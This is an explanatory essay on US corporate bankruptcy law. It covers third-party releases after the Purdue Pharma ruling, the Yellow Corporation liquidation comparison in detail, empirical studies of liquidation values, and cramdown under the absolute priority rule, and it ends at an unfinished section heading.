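The largest dispute over such releases concerned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing about 2,600 lawsuits, many of which also named members of the Sackler family, its owners. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York confirmed a plan in September 2021. The family would contribute about $4.3bn, and in return people with claims against the Sacklers would lose them, whether they agreed or not. About 95.7 percent of the votes in the main class of personal-injury claimants favoured the plan.

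A district court overturned the confirmation, and an appeals court restored it after the Sacklers raised their offer to between $5.5bn and $6bn. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the plan. It held that the Bankruptcy Code does not let a court cancel claims against someone who is not bankrupt unless the claimants consent.

The Court based its ruling in Purdue on the Code's list of what a plan may contain, not on the best-interests test. The result is stricter than Bernstein's rule because a creditor can now refuse to give up its lawsuit. Under the best-interests test, a plan could take the lawsuit from an unwilling creditor by paying what a judge estimated it to be worth. That estimate would have been hard to make in Purdue's case, since the parties disagreed about the family's liability and a Jersey court might have found that creditors couldn't reach some of the family's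 trusts.

*Issue-Driven Venue Considerations/Getting Around Purdue* (Berman, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) explains two questions the justices left open. One is whether a plan may cancel a claim against a third party if it pays that claim in full. A district court in Florida upheld such a plan for the scooter company Bird in 2025. The other is what counts as consent. Some judges accept an opt-out, where creditors who do not return a form lose their claims, while others require each creditor to actively agree. The opt-out is hard to reconcile with the best-interests test, which fully protects creditors who don't vote. A creditor who ignores the form could receive a small payout from the debtor and lose a valuable lawsuit against a third party.

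Purdue's new plan lets creditors opt in to releasing their direct claims against the Sacklers. Judge Sean Lane of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York confirmed it in *In re Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2025) on the basis that nobody loses a claim against the family without choosing to. The Sacklers will pay up to $7bn over 15 years. Part of this settles the company's own claims against them and goes to creditors generally, while the rest goes only to creditors who give up their direct claims. Those who refuse can still sue the family and collect from the company. Creditors make this choice separately from their vote on the plan.

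Lane found that the plan easily passed the best-interests test, relying on an analysis that nobody challenged. Creditors would receive at least $7.4bn in cash under the plan, compared with at most about $3.4bn in Chapter 7. The federal government would take $2bn of the Chapter 7 money, and in all but one of the scenarios that the company's adviser tested, nothing would be left for injured people, states, tribes or local governments.

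The $2bn came from an agreement Purdue made in 2020, during its bankruptcy. Purdue accepted that the government would have a claim for this amount, ranking ahead of nearly everyone else. The government agreed to forgo up to $1.775bn of it if a plan distributed enough value to states, tribes and local governments. A liquidation would involve no plan and so no discount. Lane acknowledged that this gave other creditors a reason to settle, since they might otherwise receive nothing. The law professor Jonathan Lipson called the agreement "coercive", and *The Rule of the Deal, Revisited* (Demchick 2026) re-examines his criticism. It is hard to say what the government would have claimed without the agreement. But a debtor that can make agreements affecting only the hypothetical liquidation can lower the minimum its creditors are guaranteed without taking anything from them directly.

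The right to sue the Sacklers may also be worth less under the plan than after a liquidation, even though the plan leaves it legally intact. An expert for the family estimated that one branch had assets of about $3.6bn and the other $5bn. If the family pays up to $7bn into the settlement, less may remain for claimants who sue separately. But after a liquidation, those claimants would have had to compete with thousands of others for the same money.

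The plan also discourages such lawsuits. The family can subtract certain costs of defending them from what it owes under the settlement. Demchick describes an $800m fund for this purpose and argues that the parties clearly intended it as a deterrent. Lane's comparison with Chapter 7 does not include the value of the lawsuits. For claimants who would have received nothing from the company in a liquidation, the plan passes the fuller test as long as it pays them at least as much as any value their lawsuit loses.

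## A full calculation: Yellow Corporation in 2025

In Yellow Corporation's bankruptcy, an investor challenged the liquidation analysis, which nobody did in Purdue's second case, and the judge reworked the calculation line by line. Yellow was one of the largest trucking companies in the United States, with nearly 30,000 employees, most of them members of the Teamsters union. In July 2023 it missed a payment to its pension funds. The union threatened to strike, customers took their freight elsewhere, and Yellow shut down and filed for Chapter 11 in early August.

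Yellow's plan had no going concern to preserve. The company had already sold more than $2bn of property and trucks and repaid its secured lenders in full. The plan put what remained into a trust, which would sell the last few assets, resolve disputed claims, pursue lawsuits and pay creditors by rank. A Chapter 7 trustee would have done much the same work, so the best-interests test depended on which would cost less. Judge Craig Goldblatt of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware answered that question in his *Memorandum Opinion* of 25 November 2025.

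### Why MFN wanted a Chapter 7 trustee

The objector was MFN Partners, a Boston hedge fund that was both a creditor of Yellow and its largest shareholder. According to FreightWaves' *Judge Oks Yellow Corp.'s final liquidation plan*, MFN built up a 42.5 percent stake in the days before the shutdown. It was betting that asset sales would bring in more than Yellow owed.

That bet depended mostly on the pension funds. An employer that leaves an underfunded multiemployer pension fund owes it a share of the shortfall, called withdrawal liability, and Yellow's funds originally claimed about $7.4bn. MFN and Yellow argued that almost $100bn of federal aid to troubled pension funds should count towards filling the shortfalls, which would have left Yellow owing very little. They lost in the bankruptcy court and again on appeal, but were preparing to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

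MFN also wanted someone to pursue a lawsuit in which Yellow accused the Teamsters of obstructing its restructuring. Yellow sought $137m in damages, plus compensation for the loss of a business it valued at about $1.5bn. A federal appeals court revived the suit a week before the confirmation hearing.

Under the plan, representatives of the pension funds would sit on the trust's board. MFN feared that they would drop the suit against the union and settle the funds' own claims too generously, and it argued that this showed bad faith. Goldblatt rejected the argument because the trust agreement barred board members from voting where they had a conflict of interest, and because MFN could still object in court to any settlement.

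MFN's second argument was that creditors would recover more in Chapter 7. MFN was both a shareholder and a creditor. Creditors were likely to get less than 20 cents on the dollar, so its shares would receive nothing in either procedure, and as a shareholder it had little to lose from long, risky litigation. As a creditor, it would bear part of the cost. Goldblatt noted that the usual concern in bankruptcy law is that managers will gamble with creditors' money in the hope of a return for shareholders, and that MFN was complaining of the opposite.

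Yellow's only live witness was its financial adviser, Brian Whittman of Alvarez & Marsal, who had prepared a six-page spreadsheet comparing the plan with Chapter 7. Creditors voted without such a detailed analysis because the disclosure statement left it out. None objected to the omission, and more than 92 percent by value and 90 percent by number voted for the plan, according to Alvarez & Marsal Canada's *Eleventh Report of the Information Officer* (2026), a filing with an Ontario court by the Canadian arm of Whittman's firm. The vote is weaker evidence because creditors had not seen the alternative in detail.

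### The low case

Whittman assumed $700m to distribute and $1.28bn of general unsecured claims in the high case, and $600m and $1.66bn in the low case. Goldblatt worked through the low case and found that using the high case would not materially change the result.

| Low case, $m | Plan | Adviser's Chapter 7 | Court's Chapter 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to distribute | 600.0 | 600.0 | 600.0 |
| Administrative and priority claims | –243.4 | –243.4 | –243.4 |
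| Part of those claims that would go unpaid | – | +7.7 | +7.7 |
| Small-creditor class | –45.5 | – | – |
| Trustee's fee (3%) | – | –18.0 | –18.0 |
| Extra professional costs (3%) | – | –18.0 | –18.0 |
| Further litigation | – | – | –50.0 |
| **Left for general unsecured creditors** | **311.1** | **328.3** | **278.3** |
| Existing claims | 1,664.0 | 1,664.0 | 1,664.0 |
| New claims | – | 332.8 | 83.2 |
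| **Total claims** | **1,664.0** | **1,996.8** | **1,747.2** |
| **Payout** | **18.7%** | **16.4%** | **15.9%** |

Yellow was a group of companies. Under the plan, the richer companies cover the poorer ones' administrative claims (the costs of the bankruptcy) and priority claims. In Chapter 7 they would not, so about $7.7m of these claims would go unpaid, leaving that much more for general unsecured creditors elsewhere in the group.

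The plan also pays many employees and trade suppliers with small claims in full, partly to avoid the expense of checking each claim. Employees can receive full payment on up to $7,500 of claims that have no priority. A $7,500 claim would receive about $1,230 at the payout in Whittman's Chapter 7 case. If the small creditors had shared in the general pool, it would have paid everyone about 20.9 percent, so paying them in full takes roughly two cents on the dollar from the larger creditors. The best-interests test allows this as long as the larger creditors do not fall below their floor.

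The trustee's fee, at about 3 percent, comes to $18m. Whittman allowed another $18m for the extra cost of running the Chapter 7 case.

The largest difference was in the size of the claims pool. A move from Chapter 11 to Chapter 7 resets the deadline for filing claims, and Whittman assumed this would enlarge the pool by 20 percent, or $333m. Under cross-examination, he did not dispute that the late claims filed so far came to $8m. Goldblatt thought a new deadline might attract many more claimants in a mass-injury case, but not in this one, and cut the increase to 5 percent. He gave no particular reason in the opinion for choosing 5 percent, which is $83m, or about ten times the late claims on record.

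### How much the $50m mattered

Goldblatt made two changes to Whittman's Chapter 7 case, and the opinion shows only their combined effect. In the table below, only the figures in the first and fifth rows appear in the opinion. The others come from rerunning the opinion's table with different inputs.

| New claims | Further litigation | Chapter 7 payout |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (adviser's case) | none | 16.4% |
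| 5% | none | 18.8% |
| 5% | $1.6m | 18.7% |
| 5% | $41m | 16.4% |
| 5% (court's case) | $50m | 15.9% |
| 0.5% (the $8m of late claims) | $50m | 16.6% |

Once the new claims fall to 5 percent, Chapter 7 pays about $9,300 more than the plan on a $10m claim. The difference is small, but the plan fails the test if it pays any less than Chapter 7. MFN's cross-examination had therefore eliminated the plan's advantage, and only the litigation cost that Goldblatt added restored it.

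Only $1.6m in extra costs would have brought Chapter 7 level with the plan, and Yellow's main bankruptcy lawyers alone had been charging that much every two weeks. It is hard to believe that a new trustee could have learned such a complicated case without exceeding Whittman's allowance by more than $1.6m.

Goldblatt accepted MFN's point that the plan had to pass the test for each company in the group, not just for the group as a whole. In Whittman's main analysis, it failed for Roadway Express International, Yellow Logistics and YRC Logistics Services, whose creditors would have received more in Chapter 7. Whittman then ran a second version in which these three companies bore the costs of Chapter 7 themselves instead of sharing them with the whole group, and the plan passed.

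The argument for the second version was that separate liquidations would lose economies of scale. This is partly reasonable, but a single trustee could well have handled the whole group and spread the costs. The opinion does not cover anything between the two extremes.

Goldblatt did not redo the company-by-company analysis with the new assumptions. Every company had passed when the overall Chapter 7 payout was 16.4 percent, so Goldblatt reasoned that every company would also pass at any lower figure. With 5 percent new claims, it takes about $41m of further litigation to bring the payout down to 16.4 percent. Goldblatt predicted $50m, only $9m more. Had the prediction been $35m, the plan would still have been well ahead overall, but this reasoning would not have applied and each company would have needed a new analysis.

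The shortcut is also not fully reliable, because Goldblatt's and Whittman's versions could affect individual companies differently. Goldblatt's reaches a low payout through higher costs and fewer new claims, while Whittman's reaches it through more claims. An average can hide large differences between companies in a group like this. For example, Alvarez & Marsal Canada reports that general unsecured creditors of Yellow's four Canadian companies can expect nothing under the plan.

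MFN may have benefited from an error too. The Chapter 7 columns treat the $45.5m that the plan spends on small creditors as available, but they do not appear to add those creditors' claims to the general pool, where they would belong in a liquidation. Adding $45.5m of claims lowers the 18.8 percent to 18.3 percent. The plan would then have been better than liquidation overall even without any further litigation cost, though not necessarily for each company.

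### Where the $50m came from

Goldblatt expected that a Chapter 7 trustee, being new to the case, would set back efforts to settle it. The litigation over the pension claims and the Teamsters suit might then last 18 to 24 months longer than under the plan.

The estate's rapid shrinkage was part of the evidence. The high estimate of the value available for distribution fell from $900m in November 2024 to $790m in an April 2025 analysis, and to $700m by the confirmation hearing that November. Goldblatt attributed some of this fall, though not all of it, to professional fees and litigation. Yellow's bankruptcy counsel had cost about $3.5m a month over the first two years, or about $84m in total. Spread over 18 to 24 months, $50m is $2.1m to $2.8m a month, which seems modest for disputes of this size.

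Goldblatt also drew on experience of 61 Chapter 7 business cases, 15 of which had begun in Chapter 11. In Goldblatt's view, professionals tend to persuade themselves and their clients that long, expensive litigation makes sense when a more sober assessment would show that it doesn't. A trustee might well try for a big win that would return money to shareholders, as MFN would probably have liked. But Goldblatt thought creditors would very likely end up with the same assets and similar claims as under the plan, after up to two more years of legal bills.

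Goldblatt conceded that nobody could prove this prediction right or wrong on the information then available. He defended it by arguing that judges often have to find facts about the future. For example, they decide whether a plan is feasible, and any valuation of a business includes a forecast of its profits.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that the $50m is a guess, since zero would have been a worse guess. The assumption that the extra litigation would achieve nothing is weaker. A $1.5bn lawsuit may be worth a good deal on average even if its most likely outcome is zero. On the court's figures, another $48m for creditors, about 3 percent of what Yellow said its business had been worth, would have brought Chapter 7 level with the plan. The trust could pursue the same suit, so only the additional chance of success under a Chapter 7 trustee should count. That may well have been close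 to nil, but Goldblatt did not put a figure on it.

As the estate shrank, the minimum also fell. The test compares the plan with liquidation only as of the plan's effective date, so money that Yellow spent before then is missing from both sides of the comparison. A creditor who would have done better if a trustee had taken over in November 2024 cannot use the test to recover the difference. The pension funds had blocked an earlier plan with a neutral trustee because they wanted control of the trust, and the delay that followed reduced the minimum that every other creditor could insist on.

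### After the ruling

MFN appealed but did not ask the courts to suspend the plan in the meantime. On 26 November 2025, the day after the opinion, Yellow asked Goldblatt to approve settlements with 14 pension funds, and later added a fifteenth. Goldblatt approved 12 of them in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) of 2 April and rejected the other three, including one with the New York Teamsters fund, as unreasonably high. The 12 settlements fixed the funds' claims at $1.1bn. MFN also appealed against nine of these.

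MFN's prospects as a shareholder then got worse. Geoghegan (2026) reports in *Justices Won't Review Yellow Corp. Ch. 11 Pension Liabilities* that the Supreme Court declined on 29 June to hear the case about withdrawal liability. The plan took effect two days later. According to FINRA's *Uniform Practice Advisory (UPC #57-26)* (2026), shareholders exchanged their shares under the plan for interests in the trust, which still rank behind the creditors.

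In late August the trustee, Daniel Golden, announced revised settlements worth nearly $526m, most of it for the New York Teamsters fund (Trucking Dive). The court had approved them by 10 September (Park 2026, *Yellow Corp.'s Ch. 11 Agreements With Pension Funds Approved*). *Yellow estate settles final four pension plans, MFN backs deal*, on the trade site Carrier Atlas, describes these as the last of the pension settlements and reports that MFN supported them.

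The appeal against confirmation was still undecided in July. In October, Teamsters official John Murphy (2026) told union locals in *IBT MEMO* that MFN had withdrawn its objection to the plan. If so, a higher court will probably never review the $50m prediction.

The main pension disputes ended about ten months after confirmation, which fits Goldblatt's expectation that the plan would lead to settlements. The approved settlements total about $1.63bn of claims, close to the $1.66bn that Whittman's low case assumed for all general unsecured claims and well above the $1.28bn in the high case. Murphy expects general unsecured creditors to receive less than 20 cents on the dollar, consistent with the low case's 18.7 percent.

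## How low liquidation values are, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Yellow's plan paid creditors less than three cents on the dollar above what they would have received in liquidation, which left little room for error in the estimate. But Yellow had already shut down, and a company that is still operating usually loses more value when it is broken up. Kermani and Ma measured how much more in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, using liquidation analyses they collected by hand for US public companies that filed for Chapter 11 between 2000 and 2018 and later emerged. About 400 of the analyses were detailed enough to use. Another 356 were missing from the courts' electronic records, and 105 did not break the estimate down by type of asset.

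### What a break-up would raise

For each type of asset, Kermani and Ma divide the estimated sale proceeds by the net book value (cost less depreciation). The analyses assume an orderly sale over six months to a year.

| Asset | Average industry | A low industry | A high industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, plant and equipment | 35% | Car dealers, 4% | Transportation services, 62% |
| Inventory | 45% | Restaurants, 15% | Car dealers, 88% |
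| Customers' unpaid bills | 61% | Transportation services, 20% | Furniture stores, 100% |

In clothing shops, the stock recovers 74 percent of its book value and the fixed assets only 8 percent. Other shops can sell the clothes, but many chains rent their premises, so the fixed assets they own are largely fittings made for a particular space. Fixed assets recover less when they are expensive to move, made to order or quick to wear out. These three features account for nearly 40 percent of the variation between industries. Business conditions matter less. An extra 10 percentage points of sales growth in an industry goes with a recovery rate only 1.5 points higher.

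The chemical company Lyondell estimated that its plants and equipment, which had a book value of $9.4bn, would sell for $1.6bn in a liquidation. Everything it owned would have raised about $5bn before costs of some $480m, including $151m for the trustee's 3 percent fee.

In liquidation, whole companies would fetch about 45 percent of the book value of their assets on average. But book value records past spending, so going-concern value is a more useful comparison for the best-interests test. Liquidation value was 51 percent of going-concern value for the median company in the sample, and between 32 and 74 percent for the middle half of companies. Kermani and Ma based going-concern value on the share price after the company emerged from bankruptcy, if its shares traded, and otherwise used the estimate in the plan.

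The 51 percent figure excludes the overhead costs of a liquidation, which are 5 to 10 percent of the proceeds. After those costs, the median company would yield about 46 to 48 percent of what it is worth as a business. Slightly more than half of its value is therefore above the floor and is divided under the rules on cramdown and absolute priority.

The invented company would yield 60 percent after costs in a liquidation, a higher ratio than most companies. If it had the median ratio instead, a liquidation would raise at most about $48m. The bank would take all of it, so the floor for the unsecured creditors would be zero, and the best-interests test would not stop a plan that paid them nothing. In *Boteilho Hawaii Enterprises Inc* (2023), a bankruptcy court considered a plan that offered ordinary unsecured creditors no payment.

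The figures for intangible assets, such as brands, patents and airport slots, are the least reliable in the data. Kermani and Ma reported an average recovery rate of 25 percent for them, and concluded that the growth of intangibles had not significantly reduced liquidation values. In *Intangible Asset Specificity*, Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026) trace the 25 percent to an accounting mismatch. Companies generally record the intangibles they buy but not the ones they develop themselves, whereas a liquidator can sell both. AMR, the parent of American Airlines, had routes, slots and gates on its books at $869m and expected them to sell for $3.66bn, a recovery rate of 421 percent. When Payne-Mann and Sloan include an estimate of AMR's unrecorded investment, the rate for its intangibles drops to 89 percent. The same adjustment lowers the average across industries from 25 percent to less than 3.

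This correction does not change the 51 percent, which comes directly from the dollar estimates in the liquidation analyses, but it matters to anyone who applies the industry averages to another company. Payne-Mann and Sloan also find that the growth of intangibles has reduced liquidation values after all, which suggests the floor is especially low in businesses that depend on intangibles.

Liquidation estimates are also low partly because they assume that assets are sold separately, without the staff and organisation that made them productive. A real trustee may sometimes get more by selling a whole plant, division or business, as the bid in the sewing-pattern case suggested.

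### The company's own estimate

The company that proposes a plan also prepares the liquidation analysis that the judge compares it with. The company chooses and pays the adviser, and a lower estimate makes its plan easier to confirm. Hicks's *Foxes Guarding the Henhouse* (2005), an article on the modern best-interests test, takes its title from this conflict of interest. Payne-Mann and Sloan point out that the Bankruptcy Code prescribes no procedure for the analysis. Courts accept that much of it is judgment, and the court in *Boteilho Hawaii Enterprises Inc* quoted an earlier description of the exercise as "inherently speculative".

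A small bias in the liquidation estimate can have a large effect on unsecured creditors because secured creditors are paid first. In the invented company, the bank takes its $50m whatever the estimate, so any understatement reduces only the unsecured creditors' $10m.

| Estimate of net proceeds | Left for unsecured creditors | Floor, cents on the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $60m (accurate) | $10m | 12.5 |
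| $57m (5% too low) | $7m | 8.75 |
| $54m (10% too low) | $4m | 5 |
| $50m (17% too low) | $0 | 0 |

An estimate of liquidation value that was 10 percent too low would be enough for the plan that paid 5 cents on the dollar to pass the test, although the former landlords could have blocked it with an accurate estimate.

Creditors can challenge the figures, but the cost may put them off. Suppose the company claims that a liquidation would pay 10 cents on the dollar when the true figure is 12.5. The unsecured creditors together stand to lose $2m, but the supplier with a tenth of the claims stands to lose only $200,000, and would have to hire lawyers and probably a valuer to recover it. If it won, the other creditors would benefit without having paid anything.

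Kermani and Ma doubt that companies have a strong incentive to understate liquidation values, since the median company is worth twice as much in operation as in liquidation. This argument is partly circular, because understated liquidation values would produce such a ratio. It also does not apply to the quarter of companies whose liquidation value is above 74 percent of going-concern value. And even when a company is worth far more in operation, a plan may give most of the surplus to senior creditors and leave a junior class with little more than it would receive in liquidation.

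Their comparisons with outside evidence are more persuasive.

| Outside evidence | Outside figure | Liquidation analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions of aerospace equipment | 28% | 32% |
| Auctions of construction equipment | 55% | about 60% |
| Bank lending against fixed assets | 20–30% | 35% |
| Lending against inventory | 40–48% | about 45% |
| Lending against customers' unpaid bills | 64% | 61% |

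The figures in the right-hand column are mostly slightly higher, when they should be clearly lower if companies routinely understated their assets. The auctions are the best evidence because they produced actual prices. The lending figures are less independent, since the same specialist firms appraise assets for both bankrupt companies and lenders.

Kermani and Ma also compared the estimates with the proceeds of actual Chapter 7 cases in the same industries and found similar totals. But the records of those cases are incomplete, because when collateral is worth less than the loan, the lender usually takes it and the trustee's report leaves out its value. To allow for this, Kermani and Ma tried adding none, half or all of the secured debt to the reported proceeds. This produces a wide range of totals, so the comparison is a weak test of the estimates.

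These checks make it unlikely that liquidation analyses are badly biased overall, but they cannot rule out bias in contested cases, because a few slanted estimates would hardly move the average. A company has the most reason to slant its estimate when its plan pays close to the floor, which is also when a slanted estimate would change the result. In the two auction comparisons, the estimates are off by roughly 10 and 15 percent. That is accurate enough for research on whole industries, but not for a judge deciding whether the invented company's creditors should get 12.5 cents or 5 cents.

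The checks also cover only the value of assets, which is often not what the parties dispute. The disputes in Yellow and MFN were about new claims and the cost of a trustee, and the hotel company's case depended on which creditors' claims to count. The sample also leaves out companies that never emerged from Chapter 11. Where a company filed several versions of its disclosure statement, Kermani and Ma generally used the earliest, before creditors' objections could have changed it. A better study would take companies that filed a liquidation analysis but ended up in Chapter 7, and compare each estimate with what the trustee raised.

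The court could appoint a neutral appraiser, paid from the company's assets. This would work best for land and machinery, which have market prices. It would help less with a forecast like the $50m of extra litigation in Yellow's case, and in a small bankruptcy the fee might use up whatever the unsecured creditors stood to gain. A cheaper safeguard would be to require the company to show how far each main assumption could change before its plan failed the test.

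### What happens in real liquidations

Bris, Welch and Zhu (2004), in *The Costs of Bankruptcy*, studied 225 Chapter 11 and 61 Chapter 7 cases filed in Arizona and southern New York between 1995 and 2001. Most of these companies, unlike those in Kermani and Ma's sample, were not large public corporations. By the end of a Chapter 7 case, the average company still had between 17 and 80 percent of the assets it had declared at the start, before professional fees. The range is wide because of missing collateral. In Chapter 11 the average was 107 percent.

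Missing collateral does not affect the figures for unsecured creditors. They rarely received anything in Chapter 7 but recovered between a third and a half of their claims in Chapter 11. About half of the Chapter 7 companies had no secured creditors, yet unsecured creditors still got nothing in 91 percent of those cases. Lawyers, accountants and trustees regularly took most of what was left.

Chapter 7 and Chapter 11 cases both took about two years. In their 2004 draft, Bris and colleagues concluded that Chapter 7 was probably more expensive. In a later version (2005), they concluded more cautiously that Chapter 7 appeared no faster or cheaper than Chapter 11, and that Chapter 11 seemed to preserve assets better.

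The difference in recoveries does not show what the Chapter 11 companies would have paid creditors in a liquidation, because a company with no business worth saving is more likely to choose Chapter 7. The median Chapter 11 company was also about ten times the size of the median Chapter 7 company, though Bris and colleagues report that neither size nor debt explains the difference in recoveries.

Recoveries vary greatly within Chapter 11 too. Baird, Bris and Zhu found that unsecured creditors typically collect half of what they are owed when the business has assets above $5m, and usually nothing when it has less than $200,000. In small cases, the largest unsecured debts are taxes that rank ahead of ordinary claims.

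Bris and colleagues also suspected that companies exaggerated how much they were worth when they left Chapter 11. Of 130 companies whose fate they could establish, only 67 continued as independent businesses, while 59 went into liquidation, 16 of them straight from Chapter 11. Such exaggeration makes a plan riskier for creditors who are paid in shares, even if the liquidation analysis is accurate.

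Schwarcz argues in *Bankruptcy's Redistributive Policies* (2025) that American law's bias against liquidation comes more from historical accident and lobbying than from any analysis of whether that bias creates value. It might only move value from creditors to debtors. Comparing companies that chose different procedures cannot settle which it does, because the companies already differed before they chose.

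Bernstein, Colonnelli and Iverson (2019), in *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy*, avoided that problem by using the random assignment of judges. They followed 28,000 companies that filed for Chapter 11 between 1992 and 2005, with 129,000 business sites. Judges moved about 40 percent of these companies into Chapter 7, some much more readily than others. When a judge's conversion rate in other cases was 13 percentage points higher, a company assigned to that judge was about 7.5 points more likely to end up in Chapter 7. Since the assignment was random, later differences between the sites of companies whose judges converted cases more often and those whose judges did so less often should reflect the choice of Chapter 7 or Chapter 11, not the quality of the business.

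Five years after the bankruptcy filing, liquidated sites were 17.4 percent less likely to be occupied, even counting new tenants. The gap was over 30 percent where few nearby businesses could use the premises, but liquidation made no difference where there were many potential users. Bernstein and colleagues found no sign that liquidation led to better use of the sites in markets with many potential users, as it should have if Chapter 11 mainly kept bad businesses in good buildings.

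This is the best causal evidence that liquidation can waste assets, but it concerns buildings, not payments to creditors. An empty building may have sold for a poor price, or its buyer may be waiting for the right tenant. The results also apply only to companies whose outcome depended on which judge they were assigned. In a sample of 200 cases, requests to convert came about four months after filing on average, while the best-interests test is based on a hypothetical liquidation on the plan's effective date, when the company may be in a very different state.

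Even so, the findings give a judge some idea of when to be suspicious of a steep discount. One is plausible for a specialised factory in a county with no similar businesses. If the company claims one for a warehouse surrounded by other distributors, it should have to explain why a trustee could not find a buyer at a reasonable price.

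## Cramdown and the absolute priority rule

The best-interests test sets a floor at liquidation value but does not determine who gets the value above it. Classes of creditors and shareholders divide that value by negotiating and voting on a plan, and section 1129(b) of the Bankruptcy Code limits what a judge may impose on a class that votes no.

A judge can use this power, called cramdown, only if the plan's proponent asks for it. According to the 1978 legislative history in GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the judge may approve or refuse the plan but may not rewrite it. The plan must still meet the other conditions for confirmation, including the best-interests test and acceptance by at least one impaired class. It also must not discriminate unfairly against the class that rejected it and must be "fair and equitable" to that class.

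### What "fair and equitable" requires

The rules differ for secured creditors, unsecured creditors and owners. If the invented company's bank rejects the plan, one of the three ways the company can satisfy the rule for secured claims is to keep the collateral, leave the bank's lien in place and pay the $50m over time, as long as the payments are worth $50m today. A ten-year loan of $50m at 6 percent would fail if the market rate for the same risk were 9 percent, because it would be worth only about $40m.

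The company can also sell the collateral and give the bank a lien on the proceeds. The bank may normally bid its own debt instead of cash, so it can take the property if it thinks the other bids are too low. Finally, the plan can provide the "indubitable equivalent" of the bank's claim, a phrase Congress borrowed from a 1935 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Handing over the collateral or giving the bank a lien on similar property qualifies, but giving it unsecured notes or shares in the company does not.

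If a class of unsecured creditors rejects the plan, the plan must either pay that class in full or give junior creditors and shareholders nothing on account of their old claims or shares. The second alternative is the core of the absolute priority rule.

A rejecting class of shareholders must receive the value of its shares, or the fixed sum that preferred shares may carry if that is higher, unless no class below it receives anything. Ordinary shareholders have nobody below them, so a plan can usually leave them with nothing. A further rule protects them by barring any class above them from receiving more than it is owed. If the invented company were really worth $140m, a plan that gave the unsecured creditors all the shares would pay them $90m on claims of $80m, and the shareholders could block it.

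Cramdown therefore tends to involve an expensive dispute about what the business is worth. The House committee behind the 1978 bill expected that judges would almost always need to value the business for a cramdown, but could confirm a plan without a valuation if every class accepted it.

### How the two rules differ

The invented company is worth $60m in liquidation, which sets a floor of $10m for its unsecured creditors as a group. The table applies both rules to four plans, assuming the unsecured class rejects each one.

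| Value of the business | Bank | Unsecured creditors | Shareholders | Best-interests test | Absolute priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $50m | $42m | $8m | Passes | Fails |
| $55m | $50m | $5m | $0 | Fails | Passes |
| $100m | $50m | $10m | $40m | Passes | Fails |
| $100m | $50m | $50m | $0 | Passes | Passes |

The first plan would stand if the unsecured class accepted it, even if the supplier with the $8m claim objected. The supplier would get $4.2m, more than four times its floor of $1m. It would have got $5m if the shareholders had received nothing, but it has no individual right to the difference because absolute priority protects the class, which can waive that protection by voting for the plan.

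If the class rejects the plan, the $8m for shareholders prevents confirmation, because the unsecured creditors would still be $38m short of full payment. Creditors holding a little over a third of the class's claims by amount can force a rejection. If everyone votes, $27m of claims is enough.

A class may have good reasons to accept less than absolute priority would give it. Suppose a contested valuation would take six months and cost the business $10m in fees and lost customers. Unsecured creditors who won would then share $40m, less than the $42m on offer. The creditors may also want the shareholders' cooperation, especially if the shareholders run the company.

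The second plan is the earlier example, in which the business is worth more broken up than in operation and only the best-interests test protects the creditors.

If the best-interests test were the only limit on cramdown, a company could impose the third plan. It could pay the unsecured creditors only their $10m and give the whole $40m surplus to the shareholders, who rank last. The creditors would have no legal ground for complaint, because none of them would be worse off than in a liquidation.

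### Classes of the same rank

Absolute priority compares a rejecting class with the classes below it. The ban on unfair discrimination compares it with classes of the same rank.

Suppose the company puts its suppliers, with claims of $60m, in one class and its former landlords, with claims of $20m, in another. It offers the suppliers $45m, or 75 cents on the dollar, and the landlords $5m, or 25 cents. The suppliers accept and the landlords reject. The landlords get twice their floor and the shareholders get nothing, so the plan satisfies both rules in the table. But dividing the same $50m in proportion to claims would have paid both classes 62.5 cents on the dollar.

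The Code does not define unfairness here. Many courts presume that a plan is unfair if it pays a rejecting class a materially smaller percentage of its claims than another class of equal rank, and then let the company try to justify the difference. The company might argue that it cannot operate without the suppliers who are paid more.

The comparison gets harder when some creditors have agreed to rank behind others. The House committee imagined a company that owed $100 each to trade creditors, senior bondholders and junior bondholders. The juniors had agreed to rank behind the seniors, but not behind the trade creditors. The committee considered it fair to pay the trade creditors $15, the seniors $30 and the juniors nothing, because each group's equal share is $15 and the juniors' share passes to the seniors. If the seniors got only $25, they could object even though they got more than the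 trade creditors, because they were entitled to twice as much as the trade creditors.

### Boyd and the railroads

The absolute priority rule is older than the Code. Markell (1991), in *Owners, Auctions, and Absolute Priority in Bankruptcy Reorganizations*, traces it to the law against fraudulent transfers and to the failures of the railroads, almost half of which had defaulted by 1915. Lenders could foreclose on a railroad, but hardly anyone could afford to buy one. Bondholders and shareholders therefore often agreed to set up a new company, which bought the railroad at the foreclosure sale and issued new securities to both groups. Unsecured creditors, who ranked between them, could be left with claims against the old company, which had no assets left.

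The Northern Pacific reorganised in this way in 1896. A new company bought the railroad for about $61m and planned to issue $345m of bonds and shares. The old shareholders could exchange their shares for new ones if they paid $10 or $15 a share. Joseph Boyd owned a claim for work on a small Idaho railroad that the Northern Pacific had taken over and stripped of assets. With interest and costs, the claim had grown to $71,278. The reorganisation agreement made no provision for unsecured creditors, and Boyd sued the new company.

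The company argued that Boyd was no worse off. The secured debts of $157m exceeded the railroad's supposed value, so an ordinary foreclosure would also have left nothing for unsecured creditors. In *Northern Pacific Railway Co. v. Boyd* (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. It held that creditors had to be paid before shareholders could keep an interest "for any purpose whatever", and that this "fixed principle" did not depend on evidence of the railroad's value on the day of the sale. The company could have offered Boyd preferred shares or bonds instead of cash, but it had offered nothing.

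The dissenters wanted courts to judge each case on its facts, and objected that Boyd had not shown any loss from the reorganisation. They also worried about the many other railroads that had reorganised at about the same time. But the majority had good reason to distrust the claim that nothing was left for Boyd, because the people who said the railroad was worth less than its secured debts had agreed in their own contract to value it at $345m.

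### Los Angeles Lumber and the individual dissenter

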